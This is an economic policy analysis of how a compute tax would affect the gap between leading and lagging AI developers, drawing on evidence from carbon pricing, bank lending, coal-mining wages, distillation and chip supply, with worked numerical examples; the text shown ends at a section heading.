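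These numbers shouldn't be put into the rule for the compute ratio as evidence that constrained firms hardly respond to a tax. Martinsson and colleagues measure the response to a change in the share of sales a firm has left after paying for emissions, not the response to a price. More importantly, they measure emissions per unit of sales. A firm lowers these by investing in better equipment, which the constrained firms apparently couldn't afford, so they kept paying the tax. Martinsson and colleagues don't report whether these firms also grew more slowly than their better-financed rivals, which is what matters for a leader's margin.

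The closest equivalent for AI is a developer's ability to reduce its tax by investing. Under a tax on electricity, a well-financed leader could replace its chips with ones that use half the power for the same work. In the running example, this would halve its tax to 0.125 per unit, while the laggard, unable to afford new chips, would still pay 0.25. The leader would then buy about 13.7 units and the laggard 3.2, a ratio of about 4.3, not counting the cost of the new chips.

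California's carbon market, which began in 2013, produced what looks like the opposite result. Companies there must hold a permit for each tonne their larger plants emit, and can buy permits from the state or from one another. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, compared 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. To make sure the policy itself hadn't caused a shortage of money, they sorted the companies by their finances from 2003 to 2008. They used six common indicators, including size, dividends and credit ratings, and classed a company as financially constrained if most of the six indicated that it was.

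Constrained companies cut emissions at their Californian plants by 28 to 33 per cent, compared with their plants in other states. Unconstrained companies made no detectable change. But the constrained companies increased emissions at their other plants by 18 to 29 per cent, compared with companies that had no plants in California, and their total emissions rose by as much as 21 per cent. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the analysis as if Texas or Louisiana had introduced the policy, so a general change in heavy industry is an unlikely explanation.

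The two studies are compatible because the firms responded in different ways. The Swedish firms needed money to become cleaner, and the constrained ones didn't have it. In California, constrained companies moved production to plants with spare capacity, which takes little money. Bartram and colleagues find that the plants changed how much they produced, not how cleanly they produced it. Cash-constrained firms therefore seem to respond to a tax by moving or reducing their activity, while better-financed firms either invest or pay the tax.

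The Californian result resembles the leader that keeps its 16 units, but the comparison has limits. The permits cost an average constrained company about $20 million, or 9 per cent of its tax expense. A company with plenty of money could ignore that sum far more easily than a 25 per cent tax on an AI developer's main input. The Californian companies could also shift their activity to another state. If only one state taxed compute, as Virginia does with data centres' electricity, the leader's margin might widen inside the state while the laggard trained its models elsewhere. A national tax would make this more difficult. Carbon dioxide is also an unwanted by-product, whereas AI developers compete to get compute.

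### Do lenders really cut back?

Evidence on lenders is more direct, but it supports only part of the theory. *Banking on Carbon* (Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala, 2024) examines bank loans to American companies around two carbon-market bills, California's and a federal one that passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but later failed. Companies with high emissions got shorter loans and paid higher interest. The effect was mainly on private companies, and terms for publicly listed ones hardly changed. A private laggard that depends on bank loans could therefore face worse terms than a listed leader under the same tax.

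*Corporate Lending and Cap-and-Trade Policy* (2022), a set of slides on the same research, reports no change in banks' total loan commitments or in the amount that companies drew. The banks wanted to be able to withdraw credit later, but they didn't withdraw it at once. This is evidence against the laggard's budget falling immediately from 4 to 3.6, though a laggard with shorter loans has to go back to its lenders sooner, and its budget might fall then.

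*Carbon Pricing and Household Finance* (Fliegel, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) compared household loans for the same models of petrol and diesel car across European countries. After Germany announced a carbon price, banks there raised interest rates by 0.5 percentage points, shortened the loans and lent smaller amounts. A car that burns a lot of taxed fuel is worth less as collateral, and lenders might also treat a data centre with a large tax bill as weaker collateral.

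An interest rise of that size would hardly matter in the running example. On a loan of 3, half a percentage point costs the laggard 0.015 a year, compared with the 0.4 it loses when lenders hold to a fixed multiple. For the tax to widen the margin much through finance, lenders would have to lend less, not just charge more.

### Grants and loans as an offset

A government could tax compute without favouring a rich leader by returning some of the revenue to the laggard. A small amount can be enough. If lenders advance 3 for every 1 of the laggard's own money, a grant of 0.1 brings in another 0.3 of lending and restores the whole 0.4 that the laggard lost. If the laggard needs 3.5 units to stay at the frontier, it can buy them with its budget of 4 and a loan of 0.375, which is less than a tenth of what the tax raises. The leader then has 13.2 units, about 3.8 times as many as the laggard.

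Returning the revenue in equal shares would be simpler, but it wouldn't suit anyone who wants the tax to slow AI down. If each developer receives half of the revenue and treats it as a fixed sum, the laggard's budget rises to about 6.6 and it buys 5.2 units. The leader responds by buying 15.2. The ratio falls to 2.9, but the developers buy about 20.5 units in total, slightly more than the 20 they bought before the tax.

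The theory of carbon pricing supports refunds for similar reasons. In Heider and Inderst's model, giving firms free pollution permits is equivalent to taxing them and returning the revenue in equal shares. Either policy lets an industry that is short of money invest more. Döttling and Rola-Janicka add that a later refund helps only if the firm can promise it to investors now, so a laggard that must pay for chips in January gains little from a refund in December unless a bank will lend against it.

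The harder problem is giving the money to the right firms. Governments often tie environmental help to borrowing, as Germany's state-owned bank KfW does with cheap loans for energy-saving equipment. Hoffmann and colleagues explain why this can work even when the government can't tell which firms need help. To claim a larger grant, a firm must take out a larger loan, and unnecessary debt weakens its manager's incentives. If the government chooses the amounts carefully, the extra grant isn't worth the extra debt to a firm with low costs.

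This protection depends on debt being costly to the borrower, and in the model every firm starts with nothing. An AI leader with ample funds could borrow money it didn't need, leave it in the bank and collect the grant at almost no cost. A grant for cash-constrained developers would therefore also need a direct test of their finances. The test would have to include parent companies, since a laboratory with no cash may have an owner who can fund it.

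## When does the tax narrow the leader's margin?

A uniform tax lowers the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's only if the leader cuts its purchases by a larger percentage than the laggard does. This is likely if the leader buys compute mainly to earn revenue. Paying more tax because it buys more compute isn't enough. The tax can also narrow the leader's margin in capability while the compute ratio stays the same. This happens if compute is a larger share of the leader's costs than of the laggard's, or if the laggard gets part of its strength from something the tax doesn't reach.

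### A bigger tax bill is not enough

In the benchmark contest, the leader pays four times as much tax as the laggard and still has four times the compute. Under a uniform tax, each developer's bill is the tax per unit multiplied by its compute, so the ratio of the two bills always equals the compute ratio after the tax. A rise in the leader's share of tax revenue is a sign that its compute lead is growing.

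A leader with spare funds can pay the tax out of money it would not have spent on compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. A 25 per cent tax on that would be about $2.2 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, although it has signed compute contracts worth far more. The tax alone would not force it to give up any chips this year.

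### A leader that buys compute for revenue

Suppose the leader buys compute to serve customers, rather than to beat the laggard as in the contest, and its revenue depends only on its own compute. Each extra unit earns less than the one before, because the leader serves its most valuable customers first. If revenue is 8 × √x for x units, 16 units earn 32 and cost 16. A seventeenth would earn slightly less than the 1 it costs, so the leader stops at 16, as before.

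When the price rises to 1.25, the leader cuts its compute from 16 units to 10.24, the point where its last unit earns what it costs. The laggard still spends its budget of 4, which now buys 3.2 units, so the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's falls from 4 to 3.2. The leader could have afforded to keep all 16 units, but its profit would then have been 12 instead of 12.8.

More generally, suppose revenue is k × x^b, where k is a constant and b is between 0 and 1. The last unit earns k × b × x^(b − 1). Setting this equal to the price p gives

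x = (k × b / p)^(1/(1 − b))

so the leader's price elasticity is 1/(1 − b). This is always above 1, and by the elasticity rule the compute ratio always falls. How far it falls depends on b. At 0.25 the ratio goes from 4 to about 3.7, and at 0.75 it goes to about 2. The fall is larger at 0.75 because returns diminish slowly there, so many of the leader's units earn only slightly more than they cost and a small price rise makes them all unprofitable.

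The leader passes the tax on to its customers. With b at 0.5, it earns 2 per unit of compute before the tax and 2.5 after it, a rise of 25 per cent, but its customers then buy 36 per cent less. In this model the leader's elasticity equals its customers' elasticity, so the tax narrows the ratio most when customers cut back sharply as AI gets more expensive. The narrowing also depends on customers buying less overall, rather than just switching developers. If the two developers were dividing a market of fixed size, they would be back in the contest, and the ratio would stay at 4.

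The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44 per cent a year earlier. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. If the leader in the example had the same split, with an elasticity of 2 for compute that serves customers and 1 for everything else, it would buy about 12.1 units, and the ratio would fall only to 3.8.

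Research is also meant to bring in revenue eventually, so this may understate the effect. But much of the value of research seems to come from having a better model than competitors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic plans to have AI improve itself and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. A company that believes this buys research compute to beat its rivals.

The leader may also not cut back even on compute for customers. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. If so, Anthropic's last unit of compute probably earns more than it costs, and a tax smaller than the difference would not make the company give up any compute.

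The accounts don't show b either. A leader that follows the formula always earns 1/b for each dollar it spends on compute, or $2 if b is 0.5. Anthropic earned close to that in the second quarter of 2026, at $2.08 per compute dollar, but only $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025, which would mean b was 2.5 and returns were increasing. The company links the rise to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It was buying for revenue it expected later, so a single quarter's figures can't show how fast its returns diminish.

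### When compute is a larger share of the leader's costs

So far the leader's margin has been a ratio of compute. Developers also need staff, and a developer that spends most of its money on compute has more to lose from a compute tax. To see how much more, suppose that

capability = compute^s × staff^(1 − s)

With this formula, a developer on a fixed budget does best to spend a share s of its budget on compute, whatever the price of compute. The 25 per cent tax therefore cuts its compute by 20 per cent and leaves its staff unchanged.

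Suppose s is 0.7 for the leader and 0.5 for the laggard, and both lose a fifth of their chips. The leader's capability falls by 14.5 per cent, to 0.8^0.7 of its previous level, and the laggard's falls by 10.6 per cent, to 0.8^0.5. The compute ratio is still 4, but the leader's capability relative to the laggard's has fallen by 4.4 per cent. If the shares were swapped, it would rise by 4.6 per cent.

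A leader with ample funds would regain some of its lost margin. Suppose the leader spends 16 in total on compute and staff, the laggard spends 4, and their capability ratio is also 4. If both kept spending the same amounts after the tax, the capability ratio would fall to 3.83. But the leader would find it worthwhile to raise its spending to 16.3, and the ratio would settle at 3.89.

The formula assumes that developers can replace some compute with staff. If they had to use the two in fixed proportions, the losses would be 14.9 and 11.1 per cent, which is almost the same result.

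### The coal miners' wage

The American coal industry provides a precedent in which the expensive input was labour. A 1950 national agreement set wages for members of the United Mine Workers and required mine operators to pay a royalty on each ton of coal into the union's welfare fund. The fund's trustees later sued a small company, Phillips Brothers, for unpaid royalties, and the company countersued for damages. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the company alleged that the union and the large operators had agreed to eliminate smaller companies by imposing the same terms on everyone "regardless of ability to pay". In exchange, the union would allegedly stop trying to control working hours and help finance rapid mechanisation, according to VanHofwegen's case brief of the same name.

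The Court held that antitrust law would apply to such an agreement but did not decide whether one existed. It overturned a jury's verdict against the union because the trial judge had let the jury treat lobbying the government as an illegal conspiracy in itself.

A large mine operator could gain from higher wages if its smaller rivals had to pay them too. In the model in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (Williamson, 1968), large mines rely on machinery and small mines rely on labour, so a uniform wage rise adds more to the small mines' costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a ton of coal costs 10 to produce at either kind of mine, but wages make up 7 of that at a small mine and 5 at a large one. A 25 per cent wage rise increases the cost to 11.75 at the small mine and 11.25 at the large one. If the price of coal rises by 1.75 to cover the small mines' added costs, the large mine makes an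 extra 0.5 on every ton.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, treat the wage agreement as one example of a wider strategy. A dominant company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises the price at which it can sell its original output by more than it raises its average cost. The company needs to be less exposed to the cost increase than its rivals, but Salop and Scheffman point out that it doesn't need a "deeper pocket" than theirs. It may gain even if no rival leaves the market.

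*Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986) models a single change, such as a new regulation or a higher input price, that affects every company's costs. The smaller companies don't necessarily produce less afterwards, and may even expand if the dominant company cuts its output enough to push up the product's price.

Henderson (1976), in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, objects to Williamson's explanation because the large mines would have to collude to hold up the price of coal, which is difficult with so many producers. He suggests that they did so indirectly, by agreeing with the union on the royalty. He also notes that Williamson assumes small mines couldn't escape the higher wage by leaving the union. A government survey he cites found that in 1967 nearly all workers in underground mines with 50 or more workers belonged to the union, compared with a third in mines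 with 10 to 49. A cash-constrained laggard could similarly escape a compute tax by operating in a country that doesn't have one.

Evidence that large mines gained from rising costs is mixed. Henderson studied how the shares of a few large coal companies performed while Congress considered two safety laws that were expensive for small mines. Before the 1966 law, the shares did worse than he predicted, but before the 1969 law they did better.

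In Williamson's model, the wage increase hurts small mines because they spend a larger share of their money on labour, not because of their size or finances. If the price of machinery had risen by 25 per cent instead of wages, the cost of a ton would have risen to 11.25 at the large mine and only 10.75 at the small one. A compute tax is like a rise in the price of machinery, so it would narrow the leader's margin if AI leaders spent a larger share of their money on compute than laggards do.

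### Do leaders spend a larger share on compute?

Published accounts allow only a rough comparison. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in 2025 at $7.33 billion, or 58 per cent of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Half-year figures in the Hindustan Times show that compute fell from about 71 per cent of operating costs in the first half of 2025 to 53 per cent in the first half of 2026. Total operating costs, calculated by adding the operating loss to revenue, were about $3.3 billion in the first period and $17 billion in the second.

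Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, is an example of a laggard. The newsletter China Innovation Watch reports that in the first half of 2025 Zhipu spent 1.145 billion yuan of its 1.595 billion yuan research budget on computing, or about 72 per cent. This share isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figures because it leaves out Zhipu's other costs. Zhipu's revenue and net loss add up to about 2.55 billion yuan, which would put research computing at about 45 per cent of total costs. Some of that loss may be accounting charges unrelated to running the business, so the share was probably between 45 and 72 per cent.

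Anthropic's 71 per cent for the same six months is near the top of that range, so the leader may well have been the more compute-intensive of the two. By 2026 its share had fallen to 53 per cent, near the middle of Zhipu's range a year earlier. Part of that fall came from growth in sales and marketing costs, which don't make the models more capable. Tom's Hardware reports that these costs rose 16-fold, including the cut that cloud companies take for reselling Anthropic's models. If we counted only the costs of building models, compute's share would be higher than 53 per cent.

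The figures for OpenAI are less precise. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025 and that it paid close to half of this to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Some of those payments may have been for things other than compute, and OpenAI also has other suppliers.

Chinese laggards might be more compute-intensive than American leaders because they pay lower salaries. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic but $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If a laggard used the same mix of inputs as Anthropic did in 2025, but paid half as much for everything except compute, compute would be 73 per cent of its costs and a tax would widen the leader's margin.

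The data therefore don't show whether cost shares widen or narrow the leader's margin, but the effect appears to be small. With shares of 58 per cent for the leader and 73 per cent for the laggard, the 25 per cent tax raises the capability ratio by about 3 per cent. By comparison, the compute ratio rises by 25 per cent if the leader keeps its planned cluster of 16 units.

### Can the laggard manage with less compute?

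A laggard could try to make up for lost compute by developing better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. It could also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or start from a model that another developer has published for anyone to download. Epoch AI asks whether methods like these could let a developer compete with rivals that have ten times its compute. This gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined.

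DeepSeek came close to doing this. Epoch AI estimates that R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 computing operations to train. Its more speculative estimate for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed, is ten times higher.

Distillation also saves a lot of compute, but it transfers some abilities better than others, and mathematics scores alone would greatly overstate how well it works. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models from Qwen2.5, a family published by the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest scored 94.3 per cent on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, compared with 97.3 per cent for R1. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for R1. The smallest scored 83.9 per cent on MATH but only 33.8 per cent on GPQA.

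Distillation needs a modest amount of data, and DeepSeek's took about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens. Based on all the evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. It calls the evidence patchy, partly because some studies measure savings in data and others in model size.

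The usual reply is that leaders can use the same methods, and Epoch AI mostly agrees about algorithms. Leaders read laggards' papers and hire their researchers. They can also afford more experiments, and some inventions, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, save proportionally more compute at larger scales. But a leader has no stronger model to learn from through distillation. It can only distil its own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

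Cheap methods that help a laggard catch up narrow the gap with or without a tax. A cash-constrained laggard already has good reason to use every such method it can find, so it may have few left to adopt when the tax takes effect. Whether the tax narrows the gap further depends on whether a method multiplies the laggard's compute or adds to it.

Suppose better algorithms make each of the laggard's 4 units do the work of 2.25, so it competes as if it had 9. The leader's best response is to buy 21 units, 2.33 times the laggard's effective total. After the tax, the laggard has 3.2 units, which do the work of 7.2, and the leader buys 16.8. The ratio is still 2.33 because the tax reduces both sides' compute by 20%.

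Now suppose the laggard gets its extra strength from a published model worth 5 units, which it can download regardless of the price of compute. Before the tax, it again competes as if it had 9 units, and the leader again buys 21. Of the laggard's 9 units, the tax affects only the 4 it buys, so it still has the equivalent of 8.2 afterwards. The leader then buys 17.4 units, and the ratio falls from 2.33 to 2.12.

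Published models are close to this second case, because someone else has already paid for the computing. Distillation probably lies between the two. The stronger model's outputs come from someone else's computing, but the laggard has to train on them. Epoch AI notes that good reasoning usually also takes large-scale training by trial and error, which uses the laggard's own chips. Better algorithms are closer to the first case, and finding them takes compute too. Zhipu and MiniMax use much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, so a tax would also slow their search for ways to save compute.

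The laggard might also respond to the tax by moving money from chips to researchers. If it moved 0.5 of its budget of 4, it could afford only 2.8 units of compute. The compute ratio would then rise to about 4.6 if the leader still bought 12.8 units, even if the new researchers more than made up for the lost compute. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of the leader's margin when the laggard has good substitutes for compute.

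Leaders can take some of these substitutes away. Epoch AI points out that they could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, which would make distillation much harder. Companies that publish their models can also stop. Alibaba now keeps its best models closed, and Meta, which once argued strongly for publishing, has been moving away from it. If the laggard in the example could no longer get the model worth 5 units, it would have only the 3.2 units it can buy, and the ratio would rise back to 4.

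## How much of the tax would developers actually pay?

Developers might pay only part of a compute tax at first, because chips are scarce and the companies that sell or rent them out earn enough to absorb some of it. The examples so far assume full pass-through, meaning sellers add the whole tax to the price. If sellers add less, both developers lose less compute, and most of the tax's effects on the leader's margin shrink. Over several years, as chip makers adjust production, developers would probably pay nearly all of the tax.

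### From the chip maker to the developer

Suppose a government taxes AI chips when a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, imports them. The provider pays the tax, but it can try to recover the money by charging developers higher rents or by asking for a lower price from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Nvidia can then press its own suppliers, such as memory makers, to lower their prices.

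The provider can't raise rents much if developers would respond by using far less compute, and it can't push Nvidia's price down much if Nvidia would respond by making fewer chips. *A Novel IaaS Tax Model as Leverage Towards Green Cloud Computing* (2025) applies the standard rule to rented computing: the side that responds more strongly to price pays less of the tax. For a small tax,

share paid by developers = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

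Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers cut the compute they offer when they receive one per cent less for it.

In the running example, the two developers always spend a total of 20, so their combined demand elasticity is 1. Suppose exactly 20 units of compute exist and sellers will rent them out at any price. If the price with tax were 1.25, developers would rent only 16 units and 4 would sit idle. Sellers would therefore lower their prices until developers wanted all 20 again, which happens when the price with tax is back to 1. The government takes 0.2 of this and the sellers keep 0.8, while both developers rent as much compute as they did before the tax.

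If the supply elasticity is s, the price developers pay is 1.25^(s/(1 + s)).

| Supply elasticity | Developers pay | Sellers receive | Leader's compute | Laggard's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 1 | 0.8 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.118 | 0.894 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.182 | 0.946 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 1 | 12.8 | 3.2 |

In every row, the compute ratio is 4 and the government collects 4. With fixed supply, all of that money comes out of the sellers' profits.

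Pass-through matters more when the leader doesn't follow the benchmark. If the leader still buys its planned cluster of 16 units, the ratio rises from 4 to 5 with unlimited supply. With a supply elasticity of 1, it rises to 4.83, because the leader's refusal to cut back raises the price to 1.21 for both developers. If the leader instead buys compute for revenue, with a demand elasticity of 2, the ratio falls to 3.2 with unlimited supply but only to 3.69 with a supply elasticity of 1. If supply is fixed, the ratio stays at 4 in both cases.

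### How scarce is compute in 2026?

Fixed supply means that a change in price would hardly affect how much compute gets built. The amount can still grow, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025.

Good evidence suggests that a higher price would not increase the supply of compute much soon. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that the largest cloud companies would spend even more if factories could make enough advanced processors and memory. A new chip factory can cost tens of billions of dollars, as Fortune (2026) notes, and takes years to build. Chips also need land, power and buildings, which Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts are critical to the build-out, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026).

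A tax lowers what sellers receive, though, so it matters more whether they would produce fewer chips. Nvidia has two reasons to keep production up, at least for now. It reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so chips it sells for $100 cost it about $25. If it absorbed the whole 25 per cent tax, buyers would still pay $100 including the tax, and Nvidia would keep $80, for a gross profit of about $55. It has also promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and it would lose money if it paid for parts and didn't use them.

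Data centres can have similar commitments. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule that makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. An owner bound by this rule saves little by switching chips off.

Nvidia's high margins show that it could absorb a tax, but it may pass the tax on to buyers instead. Kress says that demand exceeds supply, which suggests some buyers would pay more than Nvidia charges. If so, Nvidia could add the tax to its prices and still sell every chip. Its response to rising component costs is partial evidence of how it would respond to a tax. Nvidia is absorbing the increase on existing orders, and expects its margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent before it introduces new prices in its next financial year. If higher costs explain the whole fall, a chip that sells for $100 now costs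 about $28.50 to make. Nvidia's target of a 72 to 73 per cent margin would then require a price of about $103.60, enough to recover the entire increase. This calculation is rough because Nvidia is also changing which chips it sells.

Even if Nvidia raises its prices, cloud providers may not be able to raise theirs. A provider that already charges as much as customers will pay has to accept a lower profit until it buys fewer chips. In August, *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that the price of one type of advanced memory had risen by 20 per cent while short-term rents for Nvidia's B200 chip had stayed flat.

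Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that show B200 rents up 120 per cent since January. The two measures may cover different periods or contracts. Rents also rose for the six-year-old A100. Higher memory prices can't have raised the cost of chips built years ago, so strong demand for a limited supply is a more likely cause of the increases.

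The best evidence on how scarcity affects who pays a tax comes from fuel. *Fuel Tax Incidence and Supply Conditions* (Marion and Muehlegger, 2011) finds that consumers paid only half of a state diesel tax when American refineries were running above 95 per cent of capacity. This is what the model predicts when supply is tight, and the supply of AI chips is probably tighter still. But consumers paid the full tax on gasoline even when refineries were near capacity, so tight capacity alone doesn't guarantee that sellers will absorb part of a tax.

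### A tax on only some buyers

The fixed-supply result also requires the tax to cover everyone who might want the chips. If only one country taxes compute, sellers can send chips elsewhere. Nvidia can already shift production between markets. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, Nvidia moved capacity to a newer chip for American customers while it waited for China to approve imports of an older one.

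Suppose world supply is fixed, and buyers outside the taxing country also spend a fixed sum on compute. The price inside the country, with tax, is then

1.25 − 0.25 × the country's share of world compute

If the country normally takes half of the world's compute, its developers pay 1.125 per unit of compute, while the price elsewhere falls to 0.9. A foreign laggard with a budget of 4 could then buy 4.4 units, more than it could before the tax.

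The same formula applies to a tax that covers only some companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If a tax covered only a fifth of demand, the taxed buyers would pay 1.2, because sellers could sell to other customers instead.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, assumes that American buyers would pay almost all of a 25 per cent tariff on chips, since they have few domestic alternatives. It calculates that the tariff would add 15.6 per cent to the cost of data-centre investment. The association has an interest in making the tariff look expensive, and it assumed the pass-through rate rather than measuring it. Near-full pass-through is more plausible for a national tax than for a worldwide one.

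### How the answer changes over several years

If every country introduced the tax now, the fixed-supply row would probably be the best guess for the first year or two. Sellers would already have most of the chips or their parts, and would do better to rent or sell them at a lower profit than to leave them unused.

Nvidia then gains more freedom to cut back. Of its $390 billion in commitments, $203 billion falls due in the financial year that ends in January 2028, $92 billion in the following year, and only $26 billion after that. Memory makers and chip factories would also plan for lower profits, so a tax introduced now might lead to fewer factories opening around 2030. By then, the price developers pay could be close to 1.25, unless supply is still limited by something that money can't easily expand, such as suitable land with a power connection.

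While the supply of compute is fixed and the tax covers everyone, the sellers of compute bear most of the cost. Albrecht warns in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the cost "cascades through every product that uses the model", which is a reasonable description of the long run.

Investors may also expect the tax to be permanent and care more about what developers will pay in 2030 than about this year's price. A laggard could then find it harder to raise money even before its compute costs rise.

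### Who owns and who rents?

A developer that owns its chips has no outside supplier to absorb the tax, which could make a large difference to a laggard without cash. Suppose supply is fixed and the laggard owns 4 units but has no other money. To pay the tax on the units it uses, it has to rent some out, so it uses 3.2 and rents out 0.8. Extra units are worth less to the leader against a weaker rival, so it rents them only once the price, including tax, has fallen to 0.8 per unit. The leader then spends about 13.4, instead of its usual 16, on 16.8 units, which is 5.25 times what the laggard uses. A laggard that rented its compute would have kept all 4 units, because its supplier would have absorbed the tax.

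Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. Meta has also signed large rental deals since late 2025. xAI, now part of SpaceX, mainly uses its own Colossus data centres in Memphis, but it has agreed to rent the first of them to Anthropic.

The Chinese developer MiniMax rents compute both at home and abroad, and Tencent is leasing 100,000 chips from Oracle in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A tax that applied only in the United States or China would not cover the compute they rent in other countries.

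A developer that rents compute would still pay the tax if its contract passed new taxes on to it. OpenAI will use one Ohio campus under 20-year leases. If a lease like that made the tenant responsible for new taxes, the tenant would pay the full amount, however scarce compute was.

### A percentage or a fixed sum

Owning compute can be cheaper than renting it, because the owner doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit. Suppose a unit of compute costs the leader 1 in its own data centre and costs the laggard 1.5 to rent, and that sellers pass on the whole tax. A 25 per cent tax raises both costs by 25 per cent. A fixed charge of 0.25 per unit raises the leader's cost by 25 per cent but the laggard's by only 16.7 per cent.

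With its budget of 4, the laggard can rent 2.7 units before the tax, and the leader's best response is 13.7 units, a leader-to-laggard ratio of 5.12. The percentage tax leaves this ratio unchanged, while the per-unit tax lowers it to 4.92. If the leader rents and the laggard owns, the per-unit tax raises the ratio from 3.08 to 3.23. This case could easily arise, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute, while Meta mostly owns its compute and, according to Epoch AI, is spending heavily to catch up.

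An owner might not really be the low-cost developer, though. If the leader could rent its chips to someone else for 1.5, each unit it uses costs it 1.5 in lost rent, whatever it paid to build the data centre. The per-unit tax would then raise both developers' costs by 16.7 per cent. Owners sometimes rent to rivals, as xAI did in its deal with Anthropic.

The effect of a per-unit tax also depends on how the unit is defined. EconoTimes put the hourly rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, at $2.74 in October (*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026) and for the newer B200 at $9.52 in late November (*B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). A tax of 25 cents per chip-hour would add 9 per cent to the H100's rent but less than 3 per cent to the B200's, which would favour whoever had the newest chips. A tax per computing operation would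 reduce this difference, since the B200 performs more operations in an hour.

### What is a company's own compute worth?

A percentage tax has to be applied to a price. A developer that rents compute has a bill from its cloud provider, but a company that uses its own compute has only an internal price, which it can choose. The table shows how much that choice could matter if the leader owns its compute and doesn't rent any of it out, while the laggard rents.

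| 25 per cent tax on | Leader's unit cost with tax | Laggard's unit cost with tax | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1 | 1.5 | 5.12 |
| Leader's actual cost of 1 | 1.25 | 1.875 | 5.12 |
| Market rent of 1.5 | 1.375 | 1.875 | 4.84 |
| Internal price of 0.6 | 1.15 | 1.875 | 5.38 |

An internal price of 0.6 cuts the leader's tax to two-fifths less than it would owe on its actual costs, and widens its margin over a laggard that can't set its own internal price. Taxing the leader on the market rent instead raises its tax and narrows that margin. But if the leader could rent out its chips at 1.5, the market rent would be the neutral tax base, because it would equal the income the leader gives up by using the chips itself.

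Tax officials would find either figure hard to establish. In one October week, an index put H100 rents at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rent was $3.53, so using the second measure instead of the first would raise the tax bill by 29 per cent. Neither is necessarily what a company would pay for hundreds of thousands of chips over several years.

Basing the tax on costs, as Wyden's staff propose for the largest companies, avoids the need for a market price but makes the tax depend on accounting rules. Companies usually spread the cost of a chip over its expected life. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents were 9 to 143 per cent higher than they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years. At the top of that range, an owner taxed on the accounting value would pay tax on about 41 per cent of what a renter pays for the same chip.

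In theory, who bears a tax doesn't depend on which company sends it to the government. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues point out in *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?* that it can when some companies can evade the tax more easily than others. An integrated company such as Google has more opportunities for evasion than a company that rents its chips. Google uses its chips for its AI laboratory, cloud customers and older products, and Epoch AI can't tell exactly how it divides them. If the tax applied only to AI development, Google could assign more of its costs to the other uses.

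A per-unit tax on all the computing a data centre does avoids both problems, because officials only have to measure the amount of computing, not its value or purpose.

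## Which developers are short of cash in late 2026?

Of the large AI developers, OpenAI shows the clearest signs that its budget limits its compute, though even OpenAI still has cash in the bank. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have the most capable models, and both have relied on outside investors. Google and Meta are somewhat behind, but they have very profitable businesses to draw on. A uniform tax could therefore cut a leader's compute by more than a richer laggard's, which is the reverse of the running example.

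### How to recognise a binding budget

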